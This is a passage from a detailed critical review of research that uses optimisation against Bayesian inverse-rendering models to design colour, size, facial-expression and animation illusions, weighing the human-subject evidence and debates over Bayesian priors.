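Even if the colours people see closely matched the model's, that wouldn't prove that people reason about light. Shapiro, Hedjar and colleagues (2018) studied a picture of a tomato under a blue-green veil in *Kitaoka's Tomato*. The tomato looks red, although a typical pixel on it has red, green and blue values of 133, 168 and 164. They subtracted a heavily blurred copy of the picture from the original and added a constant, which changed the values to 163, 117 and 122, a reddish colour. The calculation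 uses no information about what the object is or how it is lit.

A fixed filter would give everyone the same answer, so it can't explain disagreement unless its settings differ between people. But it could explain why many people make the same mistake, and the eraser study doesn't compare the Bayesian model with such a filter. A picture filled mostly with green erasers could distinguish the two. Subtracting the average colour would make the erasers look greyer, but the Bayesian model would infer that they were green because its prior includes no green lights.

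### Illusions made by hand

Witzel and Toscani copied the colours of "The Dress" onto other objects. Their algorithm takes a picture of an object with a lighter and a darker part. It gives the lighter part the bluish colours of the dress and the darker part the brownish ones, and matches the average and spread of these colours to the original. They applied it to a jacket, a tie, an egg, a fish and a cropped, unrecognisable view of some sandals.

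Seventy people in a laboratory matched the colours of the new pictures and then those of the dress. People who saw the dress as whiter tended to see the other objects as whiter too. The correlation was 0.59 for the tie, 0.54 for the jacket and 0.55 for the cropped sandals, but only 0.40 for the fish and 0.25 for the egg. The colours alone therefore account for some of the disagreement, even when viewers can't identify the object. The arrangement of the picture also matters. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016) found in *#TheDress* that scrambling the original photograph reduced the difference between 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black.

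Chandra and colleagues note that this recolouring method, unlike theirs, can't find new colour schemes. Its advantage is that the dress serves as a known reference: the same people judged it and the new objects, so Witzel and Toscani could show that the disagreements were related. The eraser study made no such comparison with "The Dress", so its disagreements may have a different cause.

*Disagreeing about Crocs and socks* (Wallisch and Karlovich, 2019) describes new illusions designed from a theory of why people disagree about colours. The researchers photographed pink and mint-green Crocs, which are plastic clogs, against a black background. They adjusted coloured lights until the shoes reflected roughly grey light, and made small digital corrections where the lights weren't precise enough. A pink shoe under green light can reflect about the same light to the camera as a grey shoe in daylight,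 because the colours of the shoe and the light cancel out. The same kind of cancellation occurs in the scenes that fool a Bayesian model most.

White socks in the shoes provided a clue, since they take on the colour of the light. Viewers who assume the socks are white can work out that the light is green and the shoes are pink, while those who think the socks really are green should see grey shoes.

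In an online survey of 5,762 people, about 98% named the right colour when the shoes were in ordinary light, but they disagreed under the coloured lights. In one picture of the pink Crocs, 63% saw grey and 18% saw pink. In another, green was the most common answer at 40%, and each of the four colours offered got more than 10% of the answers. Pink was never the most common answer for the pink shoes under green light, and most people saw the mint ones as beige or orange. These results contradict Chandra and colleagues' description of the illusion as one in which most viewers correctly see coloured shoes and white socks.

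For the picture with four common answers, people who saw the socks as white were more than 12 times as likely to see the shoes as pink. Here too, it is unclear which causes which, since someone who sees pink shoes may conclude that the socks must be white. People who wear white tube socks were more likely to see the socks as white and the shoes as pink. This is better evidence that experience matters, because they presumably formed the habit before they saw the picture, but the effect was small.

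People also tended to answer consistently across pictures. Wallisch and Karlovich grouped people by which of the four answers they gave to that picture, then checked how often each group gave the same answer to each of the other four pictures. In all 16 comparisons, the group gave that answer more often than the whole sample did, by an average of 21 percentage points. Yet how people saw the Crocs had little or no relation to how they saw "The Dress". Wallisch and Karlovich suggest that how people see the Crocs depends on their assumptions about fabric, while how they see "The Dress" depends on their assumptions about light.

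The eraser model includes only the second kind of assumption. Its uniform prior makes every colour equally likely for every object, so a sock is no more likely to be white than any other colour, and its lights range only from orange through white to blue. Given a pink Croc that looks grey under green light, the model would probably infer a grey shoe and a green sock in something close to daylight, as many respondents did. It could never infer the true scene, with the pink shoe that other people saw, because it can't represent green light. To design illusions like the Crocs automatically, a modeller would have to add green light and people's expectations about sock colours to the prior.

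## Tables at the wrong distance and faces that change expression

An image doesn't separate an object's size from its distance, just as it doesn't separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light. A table twice as large and twice as far away takes up the same space in the picture. People still judge the sizes of objects fairly well at different distances, an ability called size constancy. In their second demonstration, Chandra and colleagues tried to defeat this ability with forced perspective, in which an unusual camera position makes an object look larger, smaller, nearer or farther than it is. Tourists use this trick to take photographs in which they appear to hold a monument. In the third demonstration, the researchers looked for faces whose expression seems to change when the light moves.

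### A model of tables

The table program generates a few tables of reasonable size and a camera that always points at the centre of the scene.

| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| Camera's horizontal distance from the centre | Uniform from 8 to 16 |
| Camera's direction around the centre | Uniform over the full circle |
| Camera's height | Bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 |
| Length, width and height of each table | Each uniform from 0.5 to 4 |
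| Two position coordinates of each table | Each a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 |

The model's "image" is an ordered list of the positions of the tables' corners in the picture, with noise of only 0.01. The list includes corners that another table would hide from a person, but no shading, texture or shadows.

In the main example, two tables stand far apart, but the picture seems to show one stacked on the other. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the camera is 10 units from the centre and 3 units above the floor. A table 1 unit high stands at the centre, and a larger one stands on the floor 5 units behind it, 15 units from the camera. Now shrink the larger table to two-thirds of its size and slide it towards the camera, so that every corner stays on its line of sight. The image doesn't change. The table is now 10 units away, and its feet have risen from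 the floor to a height of

$$3 \times \left(1 - \frac{10}{15}\right) = 1$$

which is exactly the height of the first table's top. A large table in the distance therefore produces the same image as a smaller one standing on the table in front.

If the camera rises to 6 units, the same calculation gives 2 instead of 1, and a gap opens in the picture between the upper table's feet and the lower table's top, whereas a real stack would stay together. Chandra and colleagues show this with two short sequences of pictures in which the camera rises, one of the true scene and one of the scene that the model inferred. Like the illusion of two rods that seem to touch, this one needs an accidental viewpoint.

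Chandra and colleagues attribute the mistake to assumptions about the sizes of real tables. Their size prior is flat, however, so all sizes within its limits are equally probable. It matters only if the true table is too big. A table 5 units long is impossible under the prior, so the model has to infer a smaller, nearer one. Within the limits, the prior on position has more influence. In the example, it makes the centre about 23 times as probable as a point 5 units away. The preference for the stack is weaker than this ratio suggests, because the same amount of image noise allows a wider range of sizes and positions for a distant table than for a near one.

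The model must also allow tables to be off the floor. If every table had to stand on the floor, the position of its feet in the picture would fix its distance for any given camera above floor level, and the far table could not be mistaken for a near one. The published listing has only two position coordinates per table. If both are horizontal, the program can't represent a stack of tables. Presumably one is vertical, or the program that produced the pictures had a third coordinate.

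The loss measures how near a table looks to the centre of the scene, not to the camera. In the stack, the far table is beyond the centre, so looking nearer to the centre also means looking nearer to the camera. A table in front of the centre would score well by looking farther from the camera. That could also produce a stack, which only requires the two tables to look equally distant.

### The Ames room

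The best-known scene of this kind is the Ames room, named after the American scientist Adelbert Ames Jr. Through a peephole it looks like an ordinary rectangular room, but one of its back corners is much farther away than the other. A builder can design one by starting with a rectangular room and sliding its corners along their lines of sight from the peephole, as the far table slid in the example. Two people of the same height standing in the back corners seem equally far away, so the nearer one looks like a giant next to the other.

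Viewers of an Ames room keep assuming that rooms have right angles and give up the assumption that adults are of similar height. The table program would do much the same, because its prior contains only rectangular tables but limits their size only loosely. A crooked table whose corners lined up with those of a rectangular one would certainly fool it. But the search can't find such a table, because it adjusts only the sizes and positions of rectangular tables. A designer could produce Ames-style furniture by letting the true corners move freely while the model continued to assume right angles.

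### Evidence that the tables fool people

Chandra and colleagues say that the pictures fool both the model and "human intuitions", and that most people infer the wrong geometry. They give no data for this, and their only experiment with participants used the erasers. They also don't report how many table searches they ran or how many succeeded. In the abstract of the 2023 thesis, Chandra cites various human-subject studies as evidence of transfer, but doesn't connect any of them to the tables.

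The stacking looks plausible in the published pictures, but it may not depend on assumptions about table sizes. A viewer who assumes that things touching in a picture also touch in the world would also see a stack. A fairer test of the model would use tables that don't touch in the image, such as a small one near the camera beside a large one far away, and ask people to judge their distances. If people and the model made similar errors across many such pictures, the assumption about touching couldn't explain it.

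### A model of faces

The face demonstration combines two earlier findings. Changing the direction of the light can make a head seem to face a different way, and small changes to a carefully constructed picture can change the expression people see. Chandra and colleagues asked whether changing only the light could alter the apparent expression of a solid face.

Their program generates faces with the 2017 version of the Basel Face Model, which Gerig, Morel-Forster and colleagues (2017) describe in *Morphable Face Models*. They built it from 3D scans of 100 women and 100 men, plus 160 scans of people showing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. Software first matches the scans point by point, so that the tip of the nose, for example, is the same point on every face. A new face is then a weighted sum:

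$$f = \mu + M_\text{id}\,\alpha_\text{id} + M_\text{exp}\,\alpha_\text{exp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average face, and the columns of the two matrices are typical ways that faces differ between people and between expressions. The weights $\alpha_\text{id}$ and $\alpha_\text{exp}$ describe one face. Each weight has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so faces close to the average are the most probable.

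The program also picks a random light direction by drawing each of its three coordinates from a separate bell curve. This makes all directions equally probable, including from below and from behind the head. The program then renders the face with Soft Rasterizer, adds pixel noise of 0.1 and infers the expression weights.

The optimiser searches for an illusion by adjusting the face and the light so that the model infers very different expressions when the light comes from the opposite direction. A matte surface is bright where it faces the light and dark where it faces away, so with a single light, reversing the direction makes the bright patches dark and the dark patches bright. Light from above falls on the forehead and the upper side of the lower lip, while light from below falls on the undersides of the brow and nose. The model therefore has to infer the expression from different parts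 of the face each time. Light from directly in front would be a poor choice because the reversed light would come from behind the head and leave the whole face dark.

Randomly generated faces mostly seem to keep their expression when the light is reversed, and the model infers the expressions in the published examples easily. Chandra and colleagues ran 100 searches, found about 10% of the results "compelling to our eyes", and published the best three. Even if their judgement was perfect, 10 successes in 100 searches would be consistent with a true success rate of about 5% to 18%.

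They also 3D-printed these three faces and reproduced the effect by shining a flashlight on them. The illusions therefore do not depend on the slight blur or missing shadows of the rendered pictures. The flashlight's rays were not parallel like those of the simulated light, so the effect survives at least some change in lighting.

### When the model is better than people

Failures most often occurred because the model didn't interpret faces as people do. In unusual light, it inferred the correct expression more reliably than people did. The search missed faces that would have fooled people because the loss didn't reward faces the model got right.

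The light prior is an obvious suspect. People generally expect light to come from above, but to the model no direction is unusual. A prior that favoured light from above would be closer to human assumptions, but it might not be enough. Suppose a face lit from below could be mistaken for a slightly different face lit from above, and the two renderings differ by 0.05 in 1,000 pixels. With independent noise of 0.1 in each pixel, the log of the likelihood ratio in favour of the truth is

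$$1000 \times \frac{0.05^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 125$$

The odds are $e^{125}$ to 1, so it would make no difference if the prior favoured light from above by 4 to 1.

The larger problem is probably in the inference. The model has an exact copy of the renderer and can combine tiny differences across thousands of pixels, which people presumably can't do. One remedy is to assume that errors in neighbouring pixels are related, so that many pixels provide little more evidence than one. If the 1,000 pixels carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the odds in favour of the truth would fall to about 3.5 to 1. A 4-to-1 preference for light from above would then be just enough to make the model choose the wrong answer. This change could make the model more useful for designing illusions.

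In *Efficient Inverse Graphics with Differentiable Generative Models Explains Trial-level Face Discriminations*, Yilmaz, Muellner and colleagues (2024) compare another inverse-rendering model with human face perception, but focus on unusual viewing angles instead of unusual light.

### Whose faces, and which expressions?

The second problem is in the prior. Chandra and colleagues note that the Basel Face Model is based mostly on European faces, so it doesn't represent the range of faces in the world. Paysan, Knothe and colleagues scanned 200 people aged 8 to 62, with an average age of about 25, for the original version (*A 3D Face Model for Pose and Illumination Invariant Face Recognition*). The 2017 version includes more people over 40, but *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) notes that its 200 people are not a random sample of any particular population.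 A viewer used to a wider range of faces may take an unusual mouth for a permanent feature where the model infers an expression. More varied scans would help, though Chandra and colleagues don't say how many of the failures this caused.

A slightly upturned mouth could belong to someone who is smiling or to someone whose mouth is always that shape, and scanning more people might not resolve this ambiguity. Egger, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models*, fitted the 2017 Basel model to photographs using only the identity weights, then only the expression weights. The two sets of reconstructions looked very similar, and for some photographs each was nearly as probable under the prior as a reconstruction using both kinds of weights.

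The ambiguity arises because identity and expression deformations overlap. If an identity deformation and an expression deformation are at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the range of weights that fit a slightly noisy shape is proportional to $1/\sin\theta$, so it is almost six times as large at 10 degrees as at a right angle. Unlike the confusion of size with distance, this ambiguity remains even when the viewer knows the exact 3D shape.

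This could account for some of the 90 or so unconvincing faces, although Chandra and colleagues don't mention it. The model might infer a smiling person under one light, and a person with a neutral expression and an upturned mouth under the other. The loss would count this as a large change in expression, even if the inferred faces had almost the same shape and looked alike to people. The designer could avoid this by also measuring the change in the inferred shape, or by requiring the model to infer the same identity under both lights. The second option is closer to the experience of someone watching a single face while the light moves.

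### Missing shadows

Some faces worked on the screen but not as 3D prints because the renderer leaves out cast shadows. *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) computes the colour of each point from the surface's own colour, its orientation and the light, without checking whether something else blocks the light. On a print, the nose casts a shadow on the cheek, and the low-angled light that suits this illusion makes the shadow long. If a nose stands out 2 centimetres from a flat cheek, its shadow is 2 centimetres long when the light strikes the cheek at 45 degrees, but about 7.5 centimetres long at 15 degrees. The shadow could hide part of the mouth or reveal where the light is.

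Worchel and Alexa (2023), in *Differentiable Shadow Mapping for Efficient Inverse Graphics*, offer a possible repair. Their method first renders the scene from the position of the light and records the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. A point that is farther from the light than the recorded distance must be in shadow. This yes-or-no test has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so they replace it with a gradual one. If $d$ is the point's distance from the light, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the recorded distances around it, the fraction of light that reaches the point is approximately

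$$\frac{v}{v + (d-m)^2} \quad \text{when } d > m$$

and 1 otherwise. Suppose that half the recorded distances near the edge of a nose's shadow are 98, for the nose, and half are 100, for the cheek. Then $m = 99$ and $v = 1$, so a point on the cheek at $d = 100$ gets half the light.

The recorded distances must also change smoothly when an object moves, so Worchel and Alexa produce them with an existing differentiable renderer. In one test, they tried to recover the position of a displaced corner of a square from the square's shadow, and the search succeeded only with this smoothing. The method is orders of magnitude faster than simulating the full path of light, and it supports spotlights, which approximate a flashlight reasonably well.

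Both the designer's renderer and the model's would have to include the shadows. According to *Efficient and Differentiable Shadow Computation for Inverse Problems*, a system that doesn't model shadows can distort an object's shape to account for the ones in an image.

If the designer's renderer had shadows but the model's did not, the model could mistake the nose's shadow for a fold in the skin. The search would then favour such errors, which people would be unlikely to share.

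### Comparing the two demonstrations

Neither demonstration includes a test on people who didn't know what they were supposed to see. This matters more for the faces. It is fairly easy to say whether two tables seem to touch, but someone who has spent weeks trying to make a face change its expression may see a change that a stranger would miss.

In other respects, Chandra and colleagues report more about the faces than about the tables. They give the number of face searches, an approximate success rate and the reasons for failure. The random faces serve as an informal control, and the prints show that the effect works outside the computer. For the tables, they published three successful pictures and no failures.

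The model's error matches the human one more closely for the tables than for the faces. Chandra and colleagues show the scene that the model inferred, a stack of tables, and say that people see the same thing. For the faces, they report that the expression seems to change, but not whether people see the two expressions that the model inferred. A face could therefore count as a success even if the model inferred fear and then surprise while people saw a frown turn into a smile. To check this, researchers could show strangers a mix of random and optimised faces, under one light at a time, and compare the expressions they name with those the model inferred.

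## When people make the same mistake as the model

Suppose people interpret images by Bayes' rule, as the model does. Whether they make the same mistake then depends on how they compare $A$, the wrong explanation of the image $x$ that the designer wants them to infer, with $B$, the true explanation.

$$\frac{p(A\mid x)}{p(B\mid x)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid A)}{p(x\mid B)}$$

The first ratio on the right comes from the viewer's prior, and the second from the viewer's account of how images form, which in the model is the renderer and its noise. The numbers below are invented.

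| Viewer | Prior odds | Fit to the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 20 to 1 for $A$ | 2 to 1 for $B$ | 10 to 1 for $A$ |
| A person with a different prior | Even | 2 to 1 for $B$ | 2 to 1 for $B$ |
| A person who notices finer detail | 20 to 1 for $A$ | 40 to 1 for $B$ | 2 to 1 for $B$ |

Neither person is fooled. The formula also only compares explanations that the viewer has thought of, so a viewer who never thinks of $A$ could agree with the model on both ratios and still give a different answer. A sampler may similarly never reach $B$.

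A designer can count on a scene fooling both the model and a person only if the two share the relevant prior, make the same assumptions about how images form, and are similarly successful at inference. They need to agree only about the chosen scene, so a viewer's beliefs about lamps don't matter when the scene is two tables that seem to be stacked.

People can also reach the model's answer through a different process. Two differences between their process and the model's may cancel out, or they may use a simple rule, like the fixed filter for Kitaoka's tomato.

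### The search favours the model's own faults

The optimiser searches for large errors, whatever their cause. Suppose that out of 10,000 scenes, 100 mislead both people and the model by 1 unit, and another five mislead only the model, by 3 units, because its sampler gets stuck. About 95% of the scenes that fool the model also fool people, so a test on random scenes would suggest that the model is an excellent match for human observers. But a search for the largest error would find one of the five scenes that fool only the model.

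The search also misses scenes that fool people but not the model, which was the most common problem with the faces. So even if a model agrees well with people on average, its adversarial scenes may not fool them. Testing this requires showing people the scenes that the search finds.

### Two tests with animations

The best controlled tests of this kind come from *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, the paper on animated stories. Ullman and colleagues developed the original version of the kitchen's audience model. They had tuned it to match human judgements and tested it on people, so there was some evidence that the model and people agreed before any optimisation began.

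Inference is also easy in this model. The cheese wants one of two tiles, the robot wants one of them or neither, and the robot's attitude to the cheese has five possible values, from very hostile to very helpful. That makes 30 combinations. Even with the extra hypotheses about irrational characters, a program can check every possibility, so it doesn't need a sampler, which could get stuck.

Chandra and colleagues generated 20 animations each of a helpful, a hindering and an indifferent robot. They made the same number by ordinary planning, in which each character pursues its assigned goals as well as it can. They showed 98 people a random selection and asked whether the robot was helping the cheese, hindering it or indifferent to it, with "unclear" as a fourth option. The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended relationship.

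| Intended relationship | Optimised animations | Ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifference | 73% | 75% |

The animations came from random seeds 0 to 19, so these figures don't depend on hand-picked examples. Participants didn't know that there were two methods, or even that a computer had made the animations.

The comparison is less demanding than the gap between 73% and 6% suggests. Guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time, so most viewers of the ordinary "helping" animations must have seen something other than help. If the cheese is already on its tile, a helpful robot has nothing to do and looks indifferent. Chandra and colleagues note that characters in the planned animations often don't interact, which also explains why these animations convey indifference so well. A simple rule, such as having the robot push the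 cheese in the direction it was already going, might have worked as well as the optimiser, but the experiment didn't test one.

The kitchen result shows that the model can predict how people will interpret new animations. It doesn't show that people share the model's errors. The optimiser writes the moves directly, so the robot has no true goal for viewers to get wrong. The result also provides no evidence about gradients, because the program built these scripts by beam search, keeping only the best partial script at each step.

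The second experiment, with the hopping lamp that mimes pulling a heavy box, had a correct answer. The viewer model simulates how the lamp would move with a weight of 0.1 and with one of 0.5, and compares both simulations with the observed motion, frame by frame. Gradient descent started from the best way to pull the light box and adjusted the lamp's effort at each moment.

Thirty-five people watched pairs of animations and chose the one with the heavier box. Nobody told them that a hopper might be miming.

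| Pair | Choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Honest heavy box and honest light box | Heavy box | 97% |
| Mime with a light box and honest light box | Mime | 95.7% |
| Mime with a light box and honest heavy box | Mime | 68.6% |

Each person probably judged each kind of pair about twice, because 95.7% matches 67 answers out of 70 but no whole number of people out of 35. If so, the last row represents 48 answers out of 70, which would be very unlikely by guessing.

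This experiment is the most direct evidence in Chandra and colleagues' work that errors transfer from the model to people. They knew the true weight and chose the wrong answer before the search, and people then gave that answer. The main limitation is that the experiment covered only one kind of hopper pulling a box up one hill.

The 68.6% is also more than the model predicts. The heaviest box it can represent weighs 0.5, so a perfect mime should only tie with a box that really weighs that much. The difference is probably because the optimiser maximised confidence. The motion that best rules out a light box is probably more strained than a typical hopper's motion with a heavy one. People's priors, unlike the model's, allow weights above 0.5, so viewers may have interpreted the extra strain as extra weight, which would have strengthened the illusion.

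### Faces in two tones

Unusual images are a good test of whether a model agrees with people, since most theories of vision make similar predictions for ordinary ones. Egger, Siegel and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rendering Best Explains Face Perception Under Extreme Illuminations*, showed people ordinary faces, silhouettes of faces and Mooney faces, which are photographs reduced to black and white with no shades of grey. They compared people's judgements with those of three models. An inverse-rendering model matched people better than either a neural network that learns to ignore changes in viewing conditions or a network trained to approximate inverse rendering in a single pass.

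The second comparison is relevant to inference because that network was designed for the same goal as the inverse-rendering model but used a faster procedure. The published abstract doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

Kapoor, Weiherer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of Mooney Faces*, argue that Mooney faces resemble real faces under extreme lighting. If so, a renderer can produce something close to a Mooney face by lighting an ordinary face in an unusual way, and a viewer could recover the face by inverting that process. They support their claim with demonstrations rather than an experiment on people.

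An inverse-rendering model can match people well overall without reproducing their illusions. Earlier experiments had found that people misjudge which way the head is turned in a Mooney face. Arora's *Understanding Human Perception Through MooneyFaces* tested whether a model of this type makes the same mistake and found that it didn't. For someone designing adversarial scenes, this result matters more than the overall match, because a search using that model would be unlikely to find the illusion.

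In other cases the model is worse than people. In *Seeing in the dark*, Yilmaz, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked 15 people to match pictures of airplanes, cars, chairs and tables. Each trial showed a target object and two candidates from other angles. One of the three pictures was normally shaded, one was a Mooney image and one was a silhouette. People chose the right candidate 91% of the time. An inverse-rendering model scored more than 10 points lower, although it had the true lighting, viewpoint and object category. The best neural networks did about as badly, even after training on 18,000 images per category.

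The model's errors partly resembled people's, since cars and airplanes were harder for both than chairs and tables. But the model also made many errors that people didn't, and a search for adversarial scenes would find those too. These extra errors could come from its inference, which runs 100 steps of gradient descent from each of six random starts and averages the results, or from its prior, which was based on only 300 example shapes per category.

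A designer might try to make the model's inference more human by allowing it less computation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that infers from a single frame which gem a character in a maze is heading for. It needs 10 simulated paths per gem, compared with more than 300,000 for an earlier method. Its answers correlated strongly with those of 200 people across this task and two harder ones.

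Making the same mistake as the model doesn't show that people use only a few samples. In the simplest maze, the program's answers with 10 samples differ from those with 1,000 by only about 3% of the total probability, so human answers that fit one will also fit the other. The difference is 36% in a task of guessing a half-spelled word from letter blocks, so human answers to that task could show whether people make the errors of a small sample or a large one.

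### Do people and generative models find the same images natural?

The priors in Chandra and colleagues' programs are short, hand-written lists of bell curves and ranges. Modern image generators learn what images are like from enormous collections of pictures, so they might be a better source of human-like priors. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 generators, 16 for images and nine for video.

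These generators learn to remove noise added to pictures. A generator's error gives a rough measure of how improbable a picture is under what the generator has learned. On its own, this error mostly reflects how complicated the picture is, so Fukiage compared pairs of pictures with nearly the same content. In 280 pairs, one picture was a normal face and the other had its eyes and mouth flipped. Half of these pairs were upright and half were upside down. In another 288 pairs, which showed rendered scenes, Fukiage made the shadows, reflections or direction of light inconsistent by mirroring part of the picture.

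People rated each picture's naturalness on a five-point scale. After screening, 143 observers remained for the faces and 105 for the scenes. Fukiage then correlated the drop in human rating with the rise in the generator's error across pairs.

| | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Median generator | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Median within each type of change | 0.41 | 0.27 |

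Much of the correlation for faces comes from an easy contrast, the Thatcher illusion, which the generators reproduced. Flipped features look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice in an upside-down one. The agreement is much weaker once such differences between types of change are removed (last row).

People and generators both tended to detect a wrong shadow if the object was a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way the shadow should point, but were less sensitive if the object had no such landmarks. People strongly disliked reflections of slightly the wrong colour, but the generators were barely sensitive to them. Larger generators were more sensitive to errors in reflections, but their responses didn't match people's any better.

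An adversarial search would exploit differences like this one. If an optimiser used a generator's error to keep its pictures natural, it could produce reflections in the wrong colour with almost no increase in that error. It could also remove shadows, which Fukiage found can lower a generator's error even though the scene becomes physically unnatural.

The study also measures a generator's errors about $p(x)$, the probability of the image and the denominator in Bayes' rule. But whether a scene fools someone depends on $p(\text{scene})$, as in the choice between a grey eraser in warm light and a tan one in white light. Two viewers can agree that a picture looks ordinary and still disagree about the colour of the eraser in it, just as people disagreed about the colour of "The Dress". So a generator could help a designer avoid odd-looking pictures, but its agreement with people about naturalness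 isn't evidence that the two would infer the same scene.

### Can a suitable prior explain any percept?

If people don't see what a Bayesian model predicts, the modeller can change the prior. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors in so many arbitrary ways that these models can fit almost any result.

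One of Bowers and Davis's examples is a model of motion that Chandra and colleagues cite as a success. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 with a prior that favours slow speeds, which has more influence when the image is unclear. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. They also added a function relating real to perceived contrast, which Bowers and Davis say had no justification except that it improved the fit. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the model could also fit this result if the prior rose again at high speeds.

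The model of light and reflectance infers a reflectance of $\hat r = w\,y$ from an image brightness $y$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the two priors. If a viewer looks at a patch with $y = 1$ and reports 0.6, the modeller can fit that report perfectly by choosing priors that give $w = 0.6$. The modeller could have fitted a report of 0.3 equally well. But once $w$ is fixed at 0.6, the model predicts −1.2 for a patch with $y = -2$, and the viewer may report something else. The model becomes unfalsifiable only if the modeller picks a new prior for every result.

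In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) distinguish the Bayesian framework from the specific models built within it. No single experiment can refute a framework, whether it is Bayesian inference or the theory of evolution. A specific model with stated priors can fail, and it should make new, testable predictions. They add that neural networks have just as many adjustable parts, though these are less visible. They also cite a study in which researchers estimated the priors from data before deriving the model's predictions from them.

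Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answer that they never said Bayesian models were more flexible than others. They object that when one set of priors fits the data, another would often fit as well, so the fit is poor evidence for either. They agree that a Bayesian model would make an important contribution if it made a novel prediction that existing non-Bayesian models don't make, but say this rarely happens.

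An optimised illusion seems to provide a prediction made in advance. The modeller specifies the prior, the optimiser generates a new picture, and the modeller records the model's answer before anyone else sees the picture. The demonstrations vary in how well they answer Bowers and Davis's criticism.

The hopper experiment comes closest to confirming a prediction that simpler theories miss. The target was fixed in advance, the result could have gone either way, and nobody had adjusted the viewer model to fit those participants' answers, so the match wasn't produced by fitting the data afterwards. But a simple rule such as "the more the hopper struggles, the heavier the box" makes the same prediction. That rule also explains why people thought the mime's box was heavier than the heavy one, which the two-weight model does not.

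The reply is weakest for the erasers, because the study didn't measure anyone's prior, so almost any answer fits the idea that viewers disagree because their priors differ. A viewer who reports the model's colour can be said to share its prior, and viewers who report the true colour or a third colour can each be said to have a different one. Bowers and Davis object to the same freedom, except that in their case the prior varies between experiments instead of between people. The study did make one prediction that could have failed, that the illusions would divide people more than the controls.

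The reply also requires modellers to count the failures. If a face that seems to change expression supports the model, the roughly 90 that weren't convincing count against it. Chandra and colleagues expect tuning the model to match people to raise the success rate. That is reasonable, but they would then need new faces to test the tuned model. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* makes a related criticism, that results in this field depend on which tasks and models researchers select. The same criticism applies to publishing the best three faces out of 100.

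### Measuring each person's prior

A stronger test would measure a person's prior first and then predict what that person will see in a new picture. The erasers would suit this well because their model is simple. Let $y$ be the logarithm of the ratio of red to blue in the image of an eraser, so that positive values are warm and negative ones are cool. This is the sum of the same quantity for the light and for the surface. If person $i$ expects the light to have an average colour of $\mu_i$, the inferred surface colour is

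$$\hat r_i = w_i\,(y - \mu_i)$$

In a first session, each participant would match the colours of erasers in a few dozen mildly ambiguous pictures. Plotting each person's matches against $y$ should give a straight line with slope $w_i$ that crosses zero at $\mu_i$. Suppose Ann expects bluish light ($\mu = -0.2$), Ben expects warm light ($\mu = 0.3$), and $w$ is 0.8 for both. For a grey image ($y = 0$), the model predicts that Ann will see a slightly warm eraser, at +0.16, and Ben a slightly cool one, at −0.24.

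The researchers would then freeze these numbers and publish them. For each person, the optimiser would search for scenes that should fool that person but not others. In a second session, everyone would see all of these scenes, along with scenes that should fool nobody. If priors explain the disagreement, Ann's own numbers should predict her answers better than Ben's numbers or the group's average. The comparison should also include a fixed colour filter, as a theory without priors.

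Ann might report warmer colours than Ben whatever she is looking at. To rule this out, some of the pictures would include a card that participants know to be white. The card reveals the colour of the light, so both should infer $y$ minus that colour, and the gap of 0.4 should almost vanish. If the gap remains, something other than the prior is causing it. The same pictures would test the other two conditions, because a person who knows the colour of the light and still gets the eraser wrong either has a different account of how images form or has trouble with the inference.

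The study would have to be larger than the original one. If the true correlation between predicted and reported differences were 0.3, the study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 35 people, the correlation would have to be about 0.46 for the same chance.

Priors measured with one kind of picture might also not carry over to another. Witzel and colleagues found that the disc a person saw as grey didn't predict how that person saw "The Dress", so the first session should use erasers rather than plain discs. Bowers and Davis cite evidence that priors can change quickly with experience, so a session full of strange lighting could alter the priors it is meant to measure.

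That effect could provide another test. Between the sessions, half of the participants could sort erasers of known colours under a warm lamp, which should move their $\mu$ towards warm light. Experimenters could measure the shift with a third set of pictures, and the model would then predict how much bluer each of the frozen scenes should look to these participants.

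## Comparison with adversarial examples for neural networks

In a well-known adversarial example, a tiny change to the pixels of a photograph makes a neural network label a panda as a gibbon. This attack differs from the eraser scenes in that the attacker edits pixels rather than scene parameters, and the observer is a neural network that labels images rather than a Bayesian model that infers a scene. If the eraser scenes mislead people and the altered panda photograph doesn't, either difference could be the reason, so the table separates the two.

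| What the optimiser edits | Network that labels images | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | Classic adversarial examples | The thermometer reading; Arce and colleagues' altered wine measurements |
| A scene, which a renderer turns into an image | Attacks through a renderer | The erasers, tables and faces |

A third difference often accompanies these two. Classic attacks change a category, such as "panda", while Chandra and colleagues tried to change a perceived colour, distance or expression. People almost never mistake a panda for a gibbon in a clear photograph, but they often misjudge colours and distances. The panda and eraser examples therefore differ in all three ways.

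### Attacking networks through a renderer

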